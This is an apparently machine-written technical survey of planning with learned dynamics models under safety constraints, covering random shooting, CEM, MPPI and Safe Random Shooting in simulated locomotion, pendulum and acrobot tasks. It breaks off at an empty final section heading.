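# Safe Planning with Learned Dynamics Models: Random Shooting and Its Constrained Variants

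## Planning with a learned model under safety limits

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program that controls some system, learns from the results of its own actions. At each time step the agent observes a state $s_t$, a list of numbers that describes the system at that moment, and picks an action $a_t$. For a motorised cart in a warehouse, the state might hold the cart's position, heading and speed, and the action might be the voltage on each motor. The agent then receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, a number that scores the step (say, metres gained towards the loading bay), and the system moves to a new state. The rule that turns a state and an action into the next state is the dynamics, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards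 count for less:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

A policy is a rule for choosing actions from states, and the agent's task is to find one with a high expected return.

The agent does not know $f$. Model-free methods improve the policy by trial and error, often over millions of steps, without estimating $f$. Model-based methods estimate $f$ from data and use the estimate to predict what an action would do. This is useful for safety because the agent can predict a crash without damaging the cart.

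### Fitting a model and rolling it forward

The raw material is a log of transitions, each one a state, the action the agent took there and the state that followed. Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, collected their first log by letting simulated robots take random actions. They then trained a neural network $\hat f_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, to predict the change in state rather than the next state itself. Two consecutive states are often so similar that the action seems to have hardly any effect, which makes the next state a poor thing to learn from directly. Training lowers the average squared error over the log $\mathcal{D}$:

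$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\in\mathcal{D}} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|(s_{t+1}-s_t)-\hat f_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big\|^2 .$$

The result is a learned dynamics model. To look several steps ahead, the agent starts from the current state, $\hat s_0 = s_t$, and applies the model repeatedly:

$$\hat s_{k+1} = \hat s_k + \hat f_\theta(\hat s_k, a_{t+k}), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, H-1 .$$

The number of steps $H$ is the horizon. From the second step on, the model predicts from its own earlier output, so an early error carries into later predictions and often grows. Nagabandi and colleagues therefore also measured the error over $H$ steps, by replaying recorded action sequences through the model and comparing the predicted states with the real ones.

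Even a good score on that test is weak evidence of safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because a prediction causes harm through the decision it leads to. An average error of two centimetres is harmless in the middle of an empty floor but can cause a collision one centimetre from a shelf.

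### The planning loop

The agent can use its learned model to compare plans before it acts. Each candidate sequence consists of $H$ future actions. The planner rolls the model forward under each candidate, adds up the predicted rewards and ranks the candidate with the highest total first.

Planners rarely carry out a whole plan. In model predictive control (MPC), as *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes it, the controller solves the planning problem over $H$ steps, applies the first action, and solves the problem again from the state it reaches. Some versions apply the first few actions before replanning. For example, the cart observes where it is, plans twenty steps, drives one, and observes again.

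The purpose of the loop is to start each new plan from a measured state. Suppose the model puts the cart three centimetres too far left at every step. After ten steps without a new observation, the plan is off by thirty centimetres or more. With an observation at every step, only one step of drift builds up before the planner corrects its starting point. *AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the penalty for following an old plan. The bound grows with the prediction error since the last replanning and with the sensitivity of the dynamics, meaning how strongly the real system amplifies a small deviation. That amplification can grow exponentially with the number of steps reused from the old plan.

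It is less clear how much of MPC's benefit comes from this correction of prediction errors. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated pusher move a T-shaped block to a target pose, using ten separately trained sets of models and 64 tasks. Replanning at every step solved 33.7 tasks on average, and replanning every four steps solved 16.8. The gap was about the same, 60 tasks against 42, when they replaced the learned model with the exact simulator, which leaves almost no prediction error to correct. Each replan also searches again and looks one step further ahead, and these effects seem to account for much of the gain.

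Replanning doesn't correct the model's errors, either. The same team trained its models at one damping setting and then made the simulated table more slippery. Under the milder changes, the planner with the learned model fell to between 4 and 23 successes even though it replanned at every step, while the planner with the exact simulator still succeeded 44 to 56 times. Model errors are an even bigger problem for safety limits, because if the model mispredicts the next state, the system can violate the limit before a new observation arrives.

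### Three ways to write a safety limit

The planners described so far choose plans by reward alone. A constrained Markov decision process also accounts for safety. A Markov decision process is the setting above, with states, actions, rewards, and dynamics in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a second signal, the safety cost $c(s_t, a_t)$, and a limit on it. In most of the planners considered here, the cost is 1 on a step that breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that respect the limit. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step would instead require an engineer to decide how much reward offsets a violation, and a large enough reward would still lead the planner to choose an unsafe plan.

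That leaves open what respecting the limit means. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common answers, of which three matter most for planning. The most popular one limits the expected total safety cost over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

A stricter one sets a limit $\xi$ at every step, with no exceptions for bad luck:

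$$c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi \quad \text{for every } t, \text{ with probability } 1 .$$

With a cost of 0 or 1, $\xi = 0$ means that no step may ever be unsafe. In between lies a limit on the probability of ever leaving a safe set $\mathcal{C}$ of states:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \in \mathcal{C} \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

In the cart example, suppose a pedestrian walkway crosses the warehouse. Each step on the walkway has a cost of 1, an episode lasts 100 steps, and the limit on the expected total cost is $d = 1$. One policy takes a shortcut past the walkway. The cart stays clear in 90% of episodes, but in the other 10% it skids and spends five steps on the walkway. The expected total cost is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, which is within the limit. The policy still fails the per-step limit, because 10% of episodes contain steps with a cost of 1. It also fails a probability limit with $\delta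 = 0.05$, because the cart leaves the safe set in more than 5% of episodes.

A different policy can get the opposite verdicts. Let the cart drive more carefully but, in 2% of episodes, stall on the walkway for 80 steps. The expected total is now 1.6, which is over the limit, while the probability of leaving the safe set is only 0.02. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent, although a suitable choice of cost can make the first imply the second. The link is an inequality that Wachi and colleagues set out:

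$$\mathbb{P}(\text{some step is unsafe}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}] .$$

An engineer who wants at most a 5% chance of any violation can therefore require an expected total of at most 0.05. This limit is safe but stricter than necessary, because it rules out the careful cart that sometimes stalls, which had only a 2% chance of a violation. At $d = 0$, limiting the expected total is equivalent to limiting the chance of a violation, because a total that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1.

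A probability limit on safety can apply to each step or to the whole episode, and the difference matters. Brunke and colleagues require each step to be safe with probability $p$. If $p = 0.99$ and violations at different steps are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without a violation is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A "99% safe" controller can therefore break the constraint in most of its episodes.

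Researchers disagree about whether per-step limits or limits on a total are harder to work with. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) treats per-step limits as much harder, since the agent must stay safe at every moment regardless of randomness. Wachi and colleagues call them easier to handle, in theory and in practice. Both views seem right, because a per-step limit is harder to satisfy but simpler to test. The agent can judge each step without remembering the earlier ones. Wachi and colleagues turn a hard cap on an episode's total into a per-step limit by tracking the remaining budget. Sampling planners also benefit from the simpler test. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020), for instance, Liu, Zhou and colleagues write the constraint into the planning problem as $c(s_{t+1}) = 0$ at each step of the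 horizon. But the planner tests predicted states, so if the model is wrong, a plan can pass the test and the cart can still break the limit.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

An agent can satisfy any of these limits once it has finished learning and still have broken them hundreds of times on the way. In a simulator that hardly matters, and on a real robot it may be the whole problem. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the stronger demand as

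$$J_c(\pi_n, f^\star) \le d \quad \text{for every episode } n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

where $\pi_n$ is the policy in episode $n$, $f^\star$ is the true dynamics and $J_c$ is the expected total safety cost. The weaker demand asks this only of the final policy. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms that aim for safety after learning typically limit a total cost, and those that promise it during learning typically limit every step.

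The stronger demand, safety during training, is hard to meet for a planner that builds its own model, because the model is least accurate in the first episodes, when there is little data. One option is to learn from an existing log without running the real system, so that training itself carries no risk. If the agent must learn while running the real system, even a proven guarantee may allow some violation. Mestres and colleagues, whose method adjusts a policy without a dynamics model, show that with high probability any violation during training stays below a bound, which shrinks with more trial runs and less biased estimates. The bound holds throughout training if the first policy is safe; otherwise, the violation only decays towards it.

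### Noise and ignorance

A prediction can be wrong for two quite different reasons. In the notation of Vignola and colleagues the system follows

$$s_{t+1} = f^\star(s_t, a_t) + w_t ,$$

where $w_t$ is random noise: a draught, a bump in the floor. No amount of data removes it. The other source is that the agent doesn't know $f^\star$. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, call this epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty due to a lack of data, and it should vanish as the data grow without limit. If the cart has never driven on a wet floor, its uncertainty about braking there is epistemic, and a few wet runs would reduce it.

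A planner can only keep a margin against noise. It has more options for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data: it can keep a margin now and drop part of it later, or collect the missing data, which is itself risky. A network that outputs a spread as well as a prediction captures only the noise. Chua and colleagues warn that this spread takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data, where a safety test most depends on it. They train an ensemble of several models on the same task and use the models' disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

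### What has to be known in advance

Someone has to supply the safety cost, or at least examples of it. Paolo, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Safe Shooting*, assume that the engineer provides both the reward and the cost as known functions of state and action. That is reasonable when "unsafe" means a temperature above a set figure, but less so when the agent observes its surroundings through a camera. Liu and colleagues address that harder case, in which the agent must also learn the cost function, and to do so it must observe violations or have records of them.

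The agent also needs somewhere safe to start, and a small example shows why. Let the state be a single number that must stay between $-2$ and $2$. The system is now at $s = 1$, and the agent knows only that its dynamics are one of these two:

$$s' = 3s + a \qquad \text{or} \qquad s' = 3s - a .$$

Suppose an agent controls one of two systems but doesn't know which. In the first, the safe actions are those from $-5$ to $-1$. In the second, they are those from $1$ to $5$. Each system alone is easy to keep safe, but no action is safe in both. A single step would show the agent which system it has, but that step may already take it out of the safe range. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) argues that, for linear systems of this kind in general, no first action is guaranteed to be safe without prior knowledge of the dynamics, and safe learning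 is impossible if the agent can't identify any safe controller in advance.

The prior knowledge can take several forms. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) starts the agent with a set of state-action pairs already known to be safe, and requires that the agent can move around inside the set without getting stuck. Vignola and colleagues assume a rough prior model with a known bound on its error, plus at least one policy that stays within the limit, with some margin, under every dynamics the bound allows. The rough model may come from old data or from a simulator. The guarantee depends on these assumptions, so it no longer covers the real cart if the cart differs from its simulator by more than the stated bound. Paolo and colleagues do not assume a safe starting policy. Their agent takes random actions for its first episode, so nothing protects the system during that episode.

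### Three questions for any safe planner

Planners that combine a learned model with a safety limit differ mainly in what they sample, what they check, and what they do when every candidate fails the check. A planner may draw candidate sequences at random, concentrate on the neighbourhood of good ones, or sample whole models as well as actions. The constraint check decides from predicted states whether a candidate counts as safe, and it can use one model or several, and any of the limits above. Every planner of this family can produce missed violations, which are candidates that pass the check but would break the constraint in reality. If every candidate fails the check, the agent must still act at the next time step, even if only by taking the least bad plan, braking, or handing over to a simpler controller.

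## Random shooting with a neural network model: the 2017 locomotion experiments

Safe sampling planners add a constraint check to a method that originally had none. Nagabandi and colleagues posted that method in 2017 and published it at the robotics conference ICRA in 2018. Their planner draws action sequences at random, predicts where each one leads, and acts on the one with the highest predicted return. Researchers in optimal control already knew this sampling technique as random shooting, because the planner "fires" a sequence of actions in simulation and checks where it lands.

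The new part was a neural network model that could represent the dynamics of legged locomotion. Earlier model-based methods that learned from little data mostly used simpler models, such as Gaussian processes, which work poorly with high-dimensional states and strongly nonlinear dynamics. The largest task the team could find for PILCO, a well-known method of that kind, had 11 dimensions. The team's own largest task had 49 and involved feet striking the ground and sliding on it.

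### Four simulated robots

The team used four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The swimmer is a chain of links in a fluid (16 state dimensions and 2 action dimensions), the hopper is a single leg (17 and 3), the half-cheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane (23 and 6), and the ant is a four-legged walker (41 and 8). Each robot had to run forward as fast as possible, and all except the hopper also had to follow a path of waypoints. The running reward is essentially forward speed minus a small penalty for large actions. The path reward increases with progress along the path and decreases with distance from it. Neither reward specifies how to move the limbs, so the planner has to find a gait.

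Training began with random actions, each component drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. For the ant, the team recorded 700 runs of 1,000 steps at 0.02 seconds per step, a little under four hours of simulated time. The network, with two hidden layers of 500 units, learned to predict the change in state. Before training, the team rescaled every component of the data to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that errors in position and velocity counted equally, and added a little noise to make the model more robust.

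A robot that twitches at random rarely runs, so the first model has seen few of the states that running involves. For most of the running tasks, the team therefore let the planner collect further data with the current model, retrained the model on old and new data together, and repeated. With $N$ candidate sequences and horizon $H$, the procedure is:

```
D_random  <- transitions from random actions
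D_planner <- empty
repeat for a fixed number of rounds:
    train f on D_random and D_planner
    for each time step:
        observe the current state s
        for k = 1 to N:
            draw a random sequence a[1], ..., a[H]
            x <- s
            R[k] <- 0
            for h = 1 to H:
                R[k] <- R[k] + reward(x, a[h])
                x <- x + f(x, a[h])
        execute the first action of the sequence with the largest R[k]
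        add the observed transition to D_planner
```

With the settings listed for each task in the paper's appendix, each decision takes $N \times H$ predictions, which is 20,000 for the running half-cheetah and 100,000 for the running swimmer. In the retraining rounds, 90% of the data came from the planner's own runs, although 30% still worked well according to the 2018 version of the paper.

| Robot and task | Random steps | Steps added by the planner | $N$ | $H$ | Time a plan covers |
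|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, running | 8,325 | about 18,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 3 s |
| Half-cheetah, running | 10,000 | 63,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.2 s |
| Hopper, running | 4,000 | 50 runs of varying length | 1,000 | 40 | 0.8 s |
| Ant, running | 700,000 | none | 15,000 | 5 | 0.1 s |
| Swimmer, path | 100,000 | none | 5,000 | 5 | 0.75 s |
| Half-cheetah, path | 200,000 | none | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 s |
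| Ant, path | 700,000 | none | 7,000 | 15 | 0.3 s |

### Fast learning, lower final reward

Nagabandi and colleagues trained the path-following models only on data from random actions. One model per robot was still enough to follow straight lines, curves and U-turns, because a new path changes the reward but not the dynamics. They compared the data use with that of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a model-free method that had the best results on these benchmarks at the time. To follow arbitrary paths, the planner needed 3% (half-cheetah), 10% (swimmer) and 14% (ant) of the data that TRPO needed just to learn to move forward. For the ant, that is 700,000 steps compared with 5 million.

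On the running task, the planner found a decent gait with 20 to 80 times fewer steps than TRPO, but its final reward stayed below TRPO's. The plateau was clearest for the hopper, which managed two or three hops in a row within 10,000 steps and then stopped improving. Its plans covered 0.8 seconds and the reward was mostly for speed, so a lunge that ended in a fall one second later could score as well as one the hopper could recover from. A safety check over the same horizon would also miss that fall.

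The team attributed the planner's suboptimal performance to the imperfect model, the short horizon and the limited number of samples. The last two would limit performance even with a perfect model. To improve on the planner, they trained a policy to imitate it and then refined that policy with TRPO. This hybrid matched the performance of TRPO alone with one-third to one-fifth of the data.

A longer horizon did not simply help. Very short horizons did badly, perhaps because the robot acted greedily and ended up in states it could not recover from. But the half-cheetah also did worse with long horizons, where the predicted position of its body drifted away from the true one. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, give a bound that shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the model's one-step error is at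 most $\delta$, and the model magnifies the difference between two states by at most a factor $\Lambda$ per step. If $\Lambda \neq 1$, the error after $H$ steps is at most

$$\delta\,\frac{\Lambda^{H}-1}{\Lambda-1}.$$

With $\delta = 1$ millimetre and $\Lambda = 1.2$, the bound is 26 millimetres after 10 steps and 187 millimetres after 20. Nagabandi and colleagues point out that shorter horizons also give the search fewer chances to exploit the model's errors.

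### How many samples are enough?

A longer horizon makes the search harder even when the model is perfect. Let $p$ be the share of all action sequences that are good enough. One random sequence misses with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent ones all miss with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of finding at least one good sequence is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

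For $P = 0.95$ and small $p$, this is roughly $3/p$.

If the action is a single number, and a sequence is good enough only when the action at every step falls in the right half of its range, then $p = 0.5^H$. With $H = 10$, one sequence in 1,024 qualifies, and the planner needs about 3,070 samples for a 95% chance of drawing one. With $H = 20$, it needs about 3.1 million, because every extra step doubles the number. The half-cheetah's action has six numbers, one for each motor, so a 20-step plan has 120 numbers, and the same rule would require about $4 \times 10^{36}$ samples.

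Yet the half-cheetah learned to run with 1,000 candidate action sequences, partly because a usable gait doesn't require every number in the sequence to be right. Replanning also helps, because the robot executes only the first action of each plan, so the best candidate only needs to start well.

A simple case shows how much this helps. Suppose the action is still a single number, $H = 20$, and the predicted return is the number of actions in the correct half. The chance that any of 1,000 random candidates has all 20 actions correct is about 0.1%, but the best candidate has about 17 correct on average. Every step counts equally toward the return, so the best candidate's first action is correct with a probability of about 17/20, or 85%. If the first action is wrong, the next plan starts from the resulting state and can often make up for it.

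This depends on each good action adding to the return by itself. Some actions, such as steering away from the goal to get through a door, help only if particular actions follow. If the later actions are random, the return may not show that the first one was good. Safety limits can also make the pessimistic calculation apply again. A sequence with 17 safe steps out of 20 still breaks a per-step limit, so if half of the actions at each step are unsafe, only a share $0.5^H$ of the candidates can pass. Nagabandi and colleagues warned that random sampling may be insufficient for longer horizons and larger action spaces.

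### The cross-entropy method: sample, select, refit

Random shooting learns nothing from its first 999 candidates when it draws the thousandth. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws its samples in rounds, and each round concentrates on the region where the previous one did well. The planner usually starts with a normal distribution for every action in the plan, with mean $\mu = 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 1$. It draws $N$ candidate sequences, scores them with the learned dynamics model and keeps the best $M$, the elites. It then refits the distribution to this set $E$ of elites. Terver and colleagues use the update

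$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k\in E} a^{(k)}, \qquad \sigma \leftarrow \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k\in E}\big(a^{(k)}-\mu\big)^2},$$

where $a^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th candidate and the operations apply separately to every number in the plan. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent executes the first action or first few actions of $\mu$. With a single round, and with the best candidate in place of the mean, CEM reduces to random shooting.

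In the 20-step example, suppose the planner draws 300 sequences per round, keeps the best 30, and sets the probability of the right half at each step to its share among those 30. That probability starts at 50% and rises to roughly 69%, 87%, and 98% over three rounds. The three rounds take 900 samples in total, whereas a single round of random shooting needs 3.1 million for a 95% chance of a perfect sequence.

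Refitting a normal distribution to the elites can fail because the distribution has only one peak. If half of the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean may run straight into it. The mean is also a new sequence that the planner may not have scored, which matters even more when candidates must pass a safety check. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes a planner that avoids part of this problem by including the current mean among the 300 candidates in every round. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) replaces the separate standard deviations with a full covariance matrix, which can also represent that two actions work well together, such as a left turn followed by a right turn.

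Planners can also reduce the number of samples they need by reusing part of the previous plan. In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, the agent executes the first part of a plan, and the next search starts from a mean that contains the rest. With this warm start, the search doesn't have to find the same route again at every replan, but the planner can also stay near an old route after a better one has opened up.

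### MPPI: weight the candidates by their return

CEM counts all elites equally and drops everything else. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) keeps all candidates and gives the better ones more weight. The planner adds random noise $\varepsilon^{(k)}$ to its current plan $\mu$, so that candidate $k$ is $a^{(k)} = \mu + \varepsilon^{(k)}$, and predicts the return $R_k$ of each candidate. The new plan is the weighted average

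$$\mu \leftarrow \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k\, a^{(k)}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(R_k/\lambda)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(R_j/\lambda)}.$$

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights favour high returns. For three candidates with predicted returns of 10, 9 and 5, the weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005 at $\lambda = 1$, and about 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24 at $\lambda = 10$. At the higher temperature, the worst candidate noticeably shifts the plan. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the best candidate, and MPPI makes the same choice as random shooting would from the same samples.

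Terver and colleagues describe MPPI as a variant of CEM, and some planners combine the two. For example, the CEM planners in *VPFlow* (2026) select elites and then weight them exponentially by their scores. Like CEM, MPPI averages action sequences, so it can turn two good routes around an obstacle into a bad route through it.

### Sampling planners for camera images

The planner of 2017 received joint positions and speeds directly from the simulator. Many recent planners start from a camera image. A network called an encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, the embedding, and the learned dynamics model predicts how the embedding changes with each action. Researchers usually call such a model a world model. The user specifies the goal as a picture, and the planner looks for the actions with the smallest predicted distance to the goal,

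$$\big\|\hat z_{H} - z_{\text{goal}}\big\|^2,$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the predicted embedding at the end of the plan and $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the embedding of the goal picture.

CEM is the usual planner for these models. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) used it to steer a ball through a maze, push a T-shaped block into place and move an agent through a door in a wall. They also tried gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each action would change the predicted distance and adjusts the actions to reduce it. Without replanning, CEM succeeded in 80% of maze trials and 86% of pushing trials, against 22% and 28% for gradient descent. Replanning raised CEM's success to 98% in the maze but only to 90% in pushing. In the wall task, it raised CEM's success from 74% to 96%.

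Terver and colleagues made a broader comparison, running CEM, two gradient methods and an optimiser from the Nevergrad library on the same learned models. Like CEM, the Nevergrad optimiser refines its samples over several rounds, but converges more slowly. The table gives success rates in percent for the team's own best model. The reaching and placing tasks use simulated robot arms in two simulators, Metaworld and Robocasa.

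| Planner | Maze | Wall | Pushing | Reach (Metaworld) | Reach past a wall (Metaworld) | Reach (Robocasa) | Place (Robocasa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 83.9 | 78.8 | 70.2 | 58.2 | 41.6 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Nevergrad | 72.7 | 35.4 | 48.0 | 29.3 | 21.0 | 30.5 | 36.9 |
| Gradient descent | 17.7 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 55.3 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 10.5 |

Gradient descent does well where the arm can move straight towards the goal. With the DINO-WM model, it beat CEM on the simpler Metaworld task, 62.2% to 44.8%. It fails in the wall task because every small step towards the goal leads into the wall, and the path through the door first leads away from the goal. CEM can find the door because some of its samples happen to go through it. However, CEM needs tuning, as Terver and colleagues report that its success is very sensitive to settings such as the number of elites, whereas they used Nevergrad without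 any tuning. Nevergrad scored slightly higher on the two Robocasa tasks, but results there vary so much between evaluations that the difference may be noise.

For the maze, wall and pushing tasks, Zhou and colleagues' CEM planner draws 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. That makes 9,000 sequences per plan, similar to the 1,000 to 15,000 that Nagabandi and colleagues used. The CEM planner looks only six model steps ahead, but each step covers five simulator actions, so a plan contains 30 actions. Large image models need a lot of computation for each prediction. Zhou and colleagues measured 53 seconds for a search with just 100 candidates and 10 rounds, which is far too slow for a moving car or a legged robot.

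*V-JEPA 2* (2025) used CEM with a learned dynamics model, V-JEPA 2-AC, to control real robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the model's training data. The arm executed one action before each new search. With 800 candidates, 10 rounds and a one-step horizon, each action took 16 seconds to plan. Averaged over the two laboratories, the arm picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. A one-step horizon avoids the exponential growth in the number of possible action sequences, which the paper names as an obstacle to long plans, but people had to break the task down by supplying pictures of intermediate goals, such as the gripper holding the cup.

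Measuring distance only at the end of the plan also weakens the case for replanning. A return summed over every step includes the effect of the first action, whereas a return based only on the final state scores each plan at a point the agent never reaches under that plan, because it replans earlier. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that this mismatch can make a good model look bad. Performance recovered on a pushing task and a two-room navigation task when they scored plans at the end of the part that the agent executes.

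MPPI also remains in use. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023) made it the default planner, with CEM as an alternative. Neither planner does better in every case. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested both without replanning in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. With the DINO-WM model, CEM's final plan solved 58 wall problems, against 36 for MPPI. With the LeWM model, MPPI solved 172 two-room problems and CEM 153, and the two were almost equal at moving a cube, with 126 and 127.

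*Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) instead trains a network to produce the action sequence directly, without a search, and uses CEM as the reference for planning time. Tian and colleagues found that extra CEM rounds can replace a plan that works with one that works only in the model.

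## Safe Random Shooting: discarding predicted violations on a pendulum and an acrobot

The simplest way to make random shooting safer is to keep the sampling unchanged and alter how the planner ranks candidate action sequences. Safe Random Shooting (S-RS) does this. It is the simplest of the three planners available in Guided Safe Shooting, a method that Paolo and colleagues at Huawei's Noah's Ark laboratory posted in June 2022 and revised in September 2024. Guided Safe Shooting takes random actions in the first episode. Before each later episode, it retrains its dynamics model on all the data recorded so far, then uses that model to plan every step.

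### Lowest cost first, then highest reward

S-RS gives each candidate sequence two scores, a predicted return $R$ and a predicted safety cost $C$:

$$R = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \gamma^k\, r(\hat s_k, a_k), \qquad C = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \gamma^k\, c(\hat s_k, a_k).$$

Each step's cost $c$ is 0 or 1, and the planner looks at $C$ first:

```
observe the current state s
for i = 1 to N:
    draw a random sequence a[0], ..., a[H]
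    x <- s
    R[i] <- 0
    C[i] <- 0
    for k = 0 to H:
        R[i] <- R[i] + gamma^k * reward(x, a[k])
        C[i] <- C[i] + gamma^k * cost(x, a[k])
        x <- f(x, a[k])
keep the sequences with the lowest C[i]
among these, take the one with the highest R[i]
execute its first action
```

Suppose the planner draws five candidates, with a horizon of 10 and a discount of 0.99.

| Candidate | Predicted return | Predicted violations | Predicted safety cost |
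|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18.2 | steps 6 and 7 | 1.87 |
| B | 15.9 | step 9 | 0.91 |
| C | 14.1 | none | 0 |
| D | 12.7 | none | 0 |
| E | 9.3 | none | 0 |

Plain random shooting would execute the first action of A. S-RS discards A and B, whatever their returns, because each has a predicted violation. It then executes the first action of C, which has the highest return among the remaining candidates.

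That is strict on B, whose only violation lies nine steps ahead. The agent would replan eight times before reaching that step, and it would never carry out B's ninth step as drawn. So the planner can pass over a good first action because it happened to draw a bad later one. More samples reduce the problem, since another candidate may start the same way and end safely.

### When no candidate is safe

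S-RS has no separate rule for when every candidate breaks the constraint, so it still picks the plan with the lowest discounted cost. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a single violation has a cost of $0.99^8 \approx 0.92$ at step 8 and $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$ at step 2, so the planner picks the plan with the later violation regardless of the rewards.

Postponing a violation makes sense for a planner that replans at every step, because it has more chances to find a way out. But the preference is a side effect of discounting, and it changes with $\gamma$. At 0.99 and a horizon of 10, any plan with one violation beats any plan with two, since two cost at least 1.82. At 0.9, violations at steps 9 and 10 together cost only 0.74, so the planner would prefer them to a single violation at step 1, which costs 0.9. With no discount at all, one early and one late violation cost the same, and the reward breaks the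 tie. The 0-or-1 cost also ignores severity, so a plan that barely crosses the limit scores no better than one that goes far past it. (With several constraints, there is the further matter of which one to relax.)

How often the planner has no safe candidate depends on $q$, the share of all sequences that the model predicts to be safe. As with good sequences in plain random shooting, all $N$ samples miss with probability $(1-q)^N$. With $N = 100$ and $q = 0.05$, this is 0.6%, or about one step in a 200-step episode. With $q = 0.01$, it is 37%. Because $q$ shrinks as the system gets close to the limit, the planner is most likely to lack a safe candidate there, where it most needs one.

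At $q = 0.01$, going from 100 to 500 samples would cut the chance from 37% to 0.7%. The choice of 100 comes from an earlier study of random shooting without constraints, *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning* (Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas, 2021), where extra samples mattered much less. On the exact dynamics of an acrobot, that planner got a mean reward of 2.10 with 100 sequences, 2.27 with 500 and 2.29 with 1,000. Settling for 100 to save computation was reasonable when only reward mattered, but 100 may be too few for safety.

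### Two tasks and one deterministic model

Paolo and colleagues tested their planners on two simulated tasks with episodes of 200 steps. In the first, the goal is to swing a pendulum upright with a motor and hold it there. The reward is mostly the negative of the squared angle from upright. Angles between 20° and 30° on one side of the vertical are unsafe, but the pendulum can still reach the top from the other side, so a perfect agent would lose little reward by obeying the constraint.

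The second task uses an acrobot, a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links. The agent chooses among three torques, $-1$, 0 and 1. The reward is the height of the tip above its hanging position, from 0 to 4, and any height above 3 is unsafe. This task leaves less room for error than the first, because raising the tip increases the reward but also brings it closer to the unsafe region. The team compares this to cooling a room, where the controller uses the least power when it lets the temperature rise, but must not let it rise too far.

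All the planners used a 10-step horizon. S-RS drew 100 action sequences per decision, at most 0.17% of the 59,049 possible on the acrobot. It was given the exact cost function, so it only had to learn how its actions would change the system's state.

For that it used a deterministic version of a model from the 2021 study, which shares two authors with Guided Safe Shooting. The model has a small neural network for each state variable, and the networks predict the variables one after another, each also receiving the values already predicted. During training each network outputs a mean and a spread, but the planner uses only the mean, so every candidate gets one predicted future.

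Kégl and colleagues had good evidence for leaving out the spread, at least for reward. They scored each model by the reward a random-shooting planner earned with it, on a scale where random actions score 0% and planning with the exact dynamics scores 100%. When the acrobot's angles were represented as sines and cosines, the deterministic model scored 98.7% and its probabilistic version scored 98.2%. The difference was well within the error.

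The result reversed when the model had to predict raw angles, which jump from 180° to −180° as a link rolls over. A model that could represent two separate outcomes scored 96.3%, while its deterministic version scored 70.9%. Near the jump, the deterministic model predicted the average of the two outcomes, an angle the acrobot would never be at. The same averaging can make a safety check fail. If the tip will reach either 2.6 or 3.2 and the model predicts 2.9, the plan passes even though 3.2 would violate the limit. Guided Safe Shooting avoids this jump by using sines and cosines, but other systems have discontinuities that a change of coordinates can't remove, such as when a foot either catches on a step or clears it.

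### What the constraint bought, and what it cost

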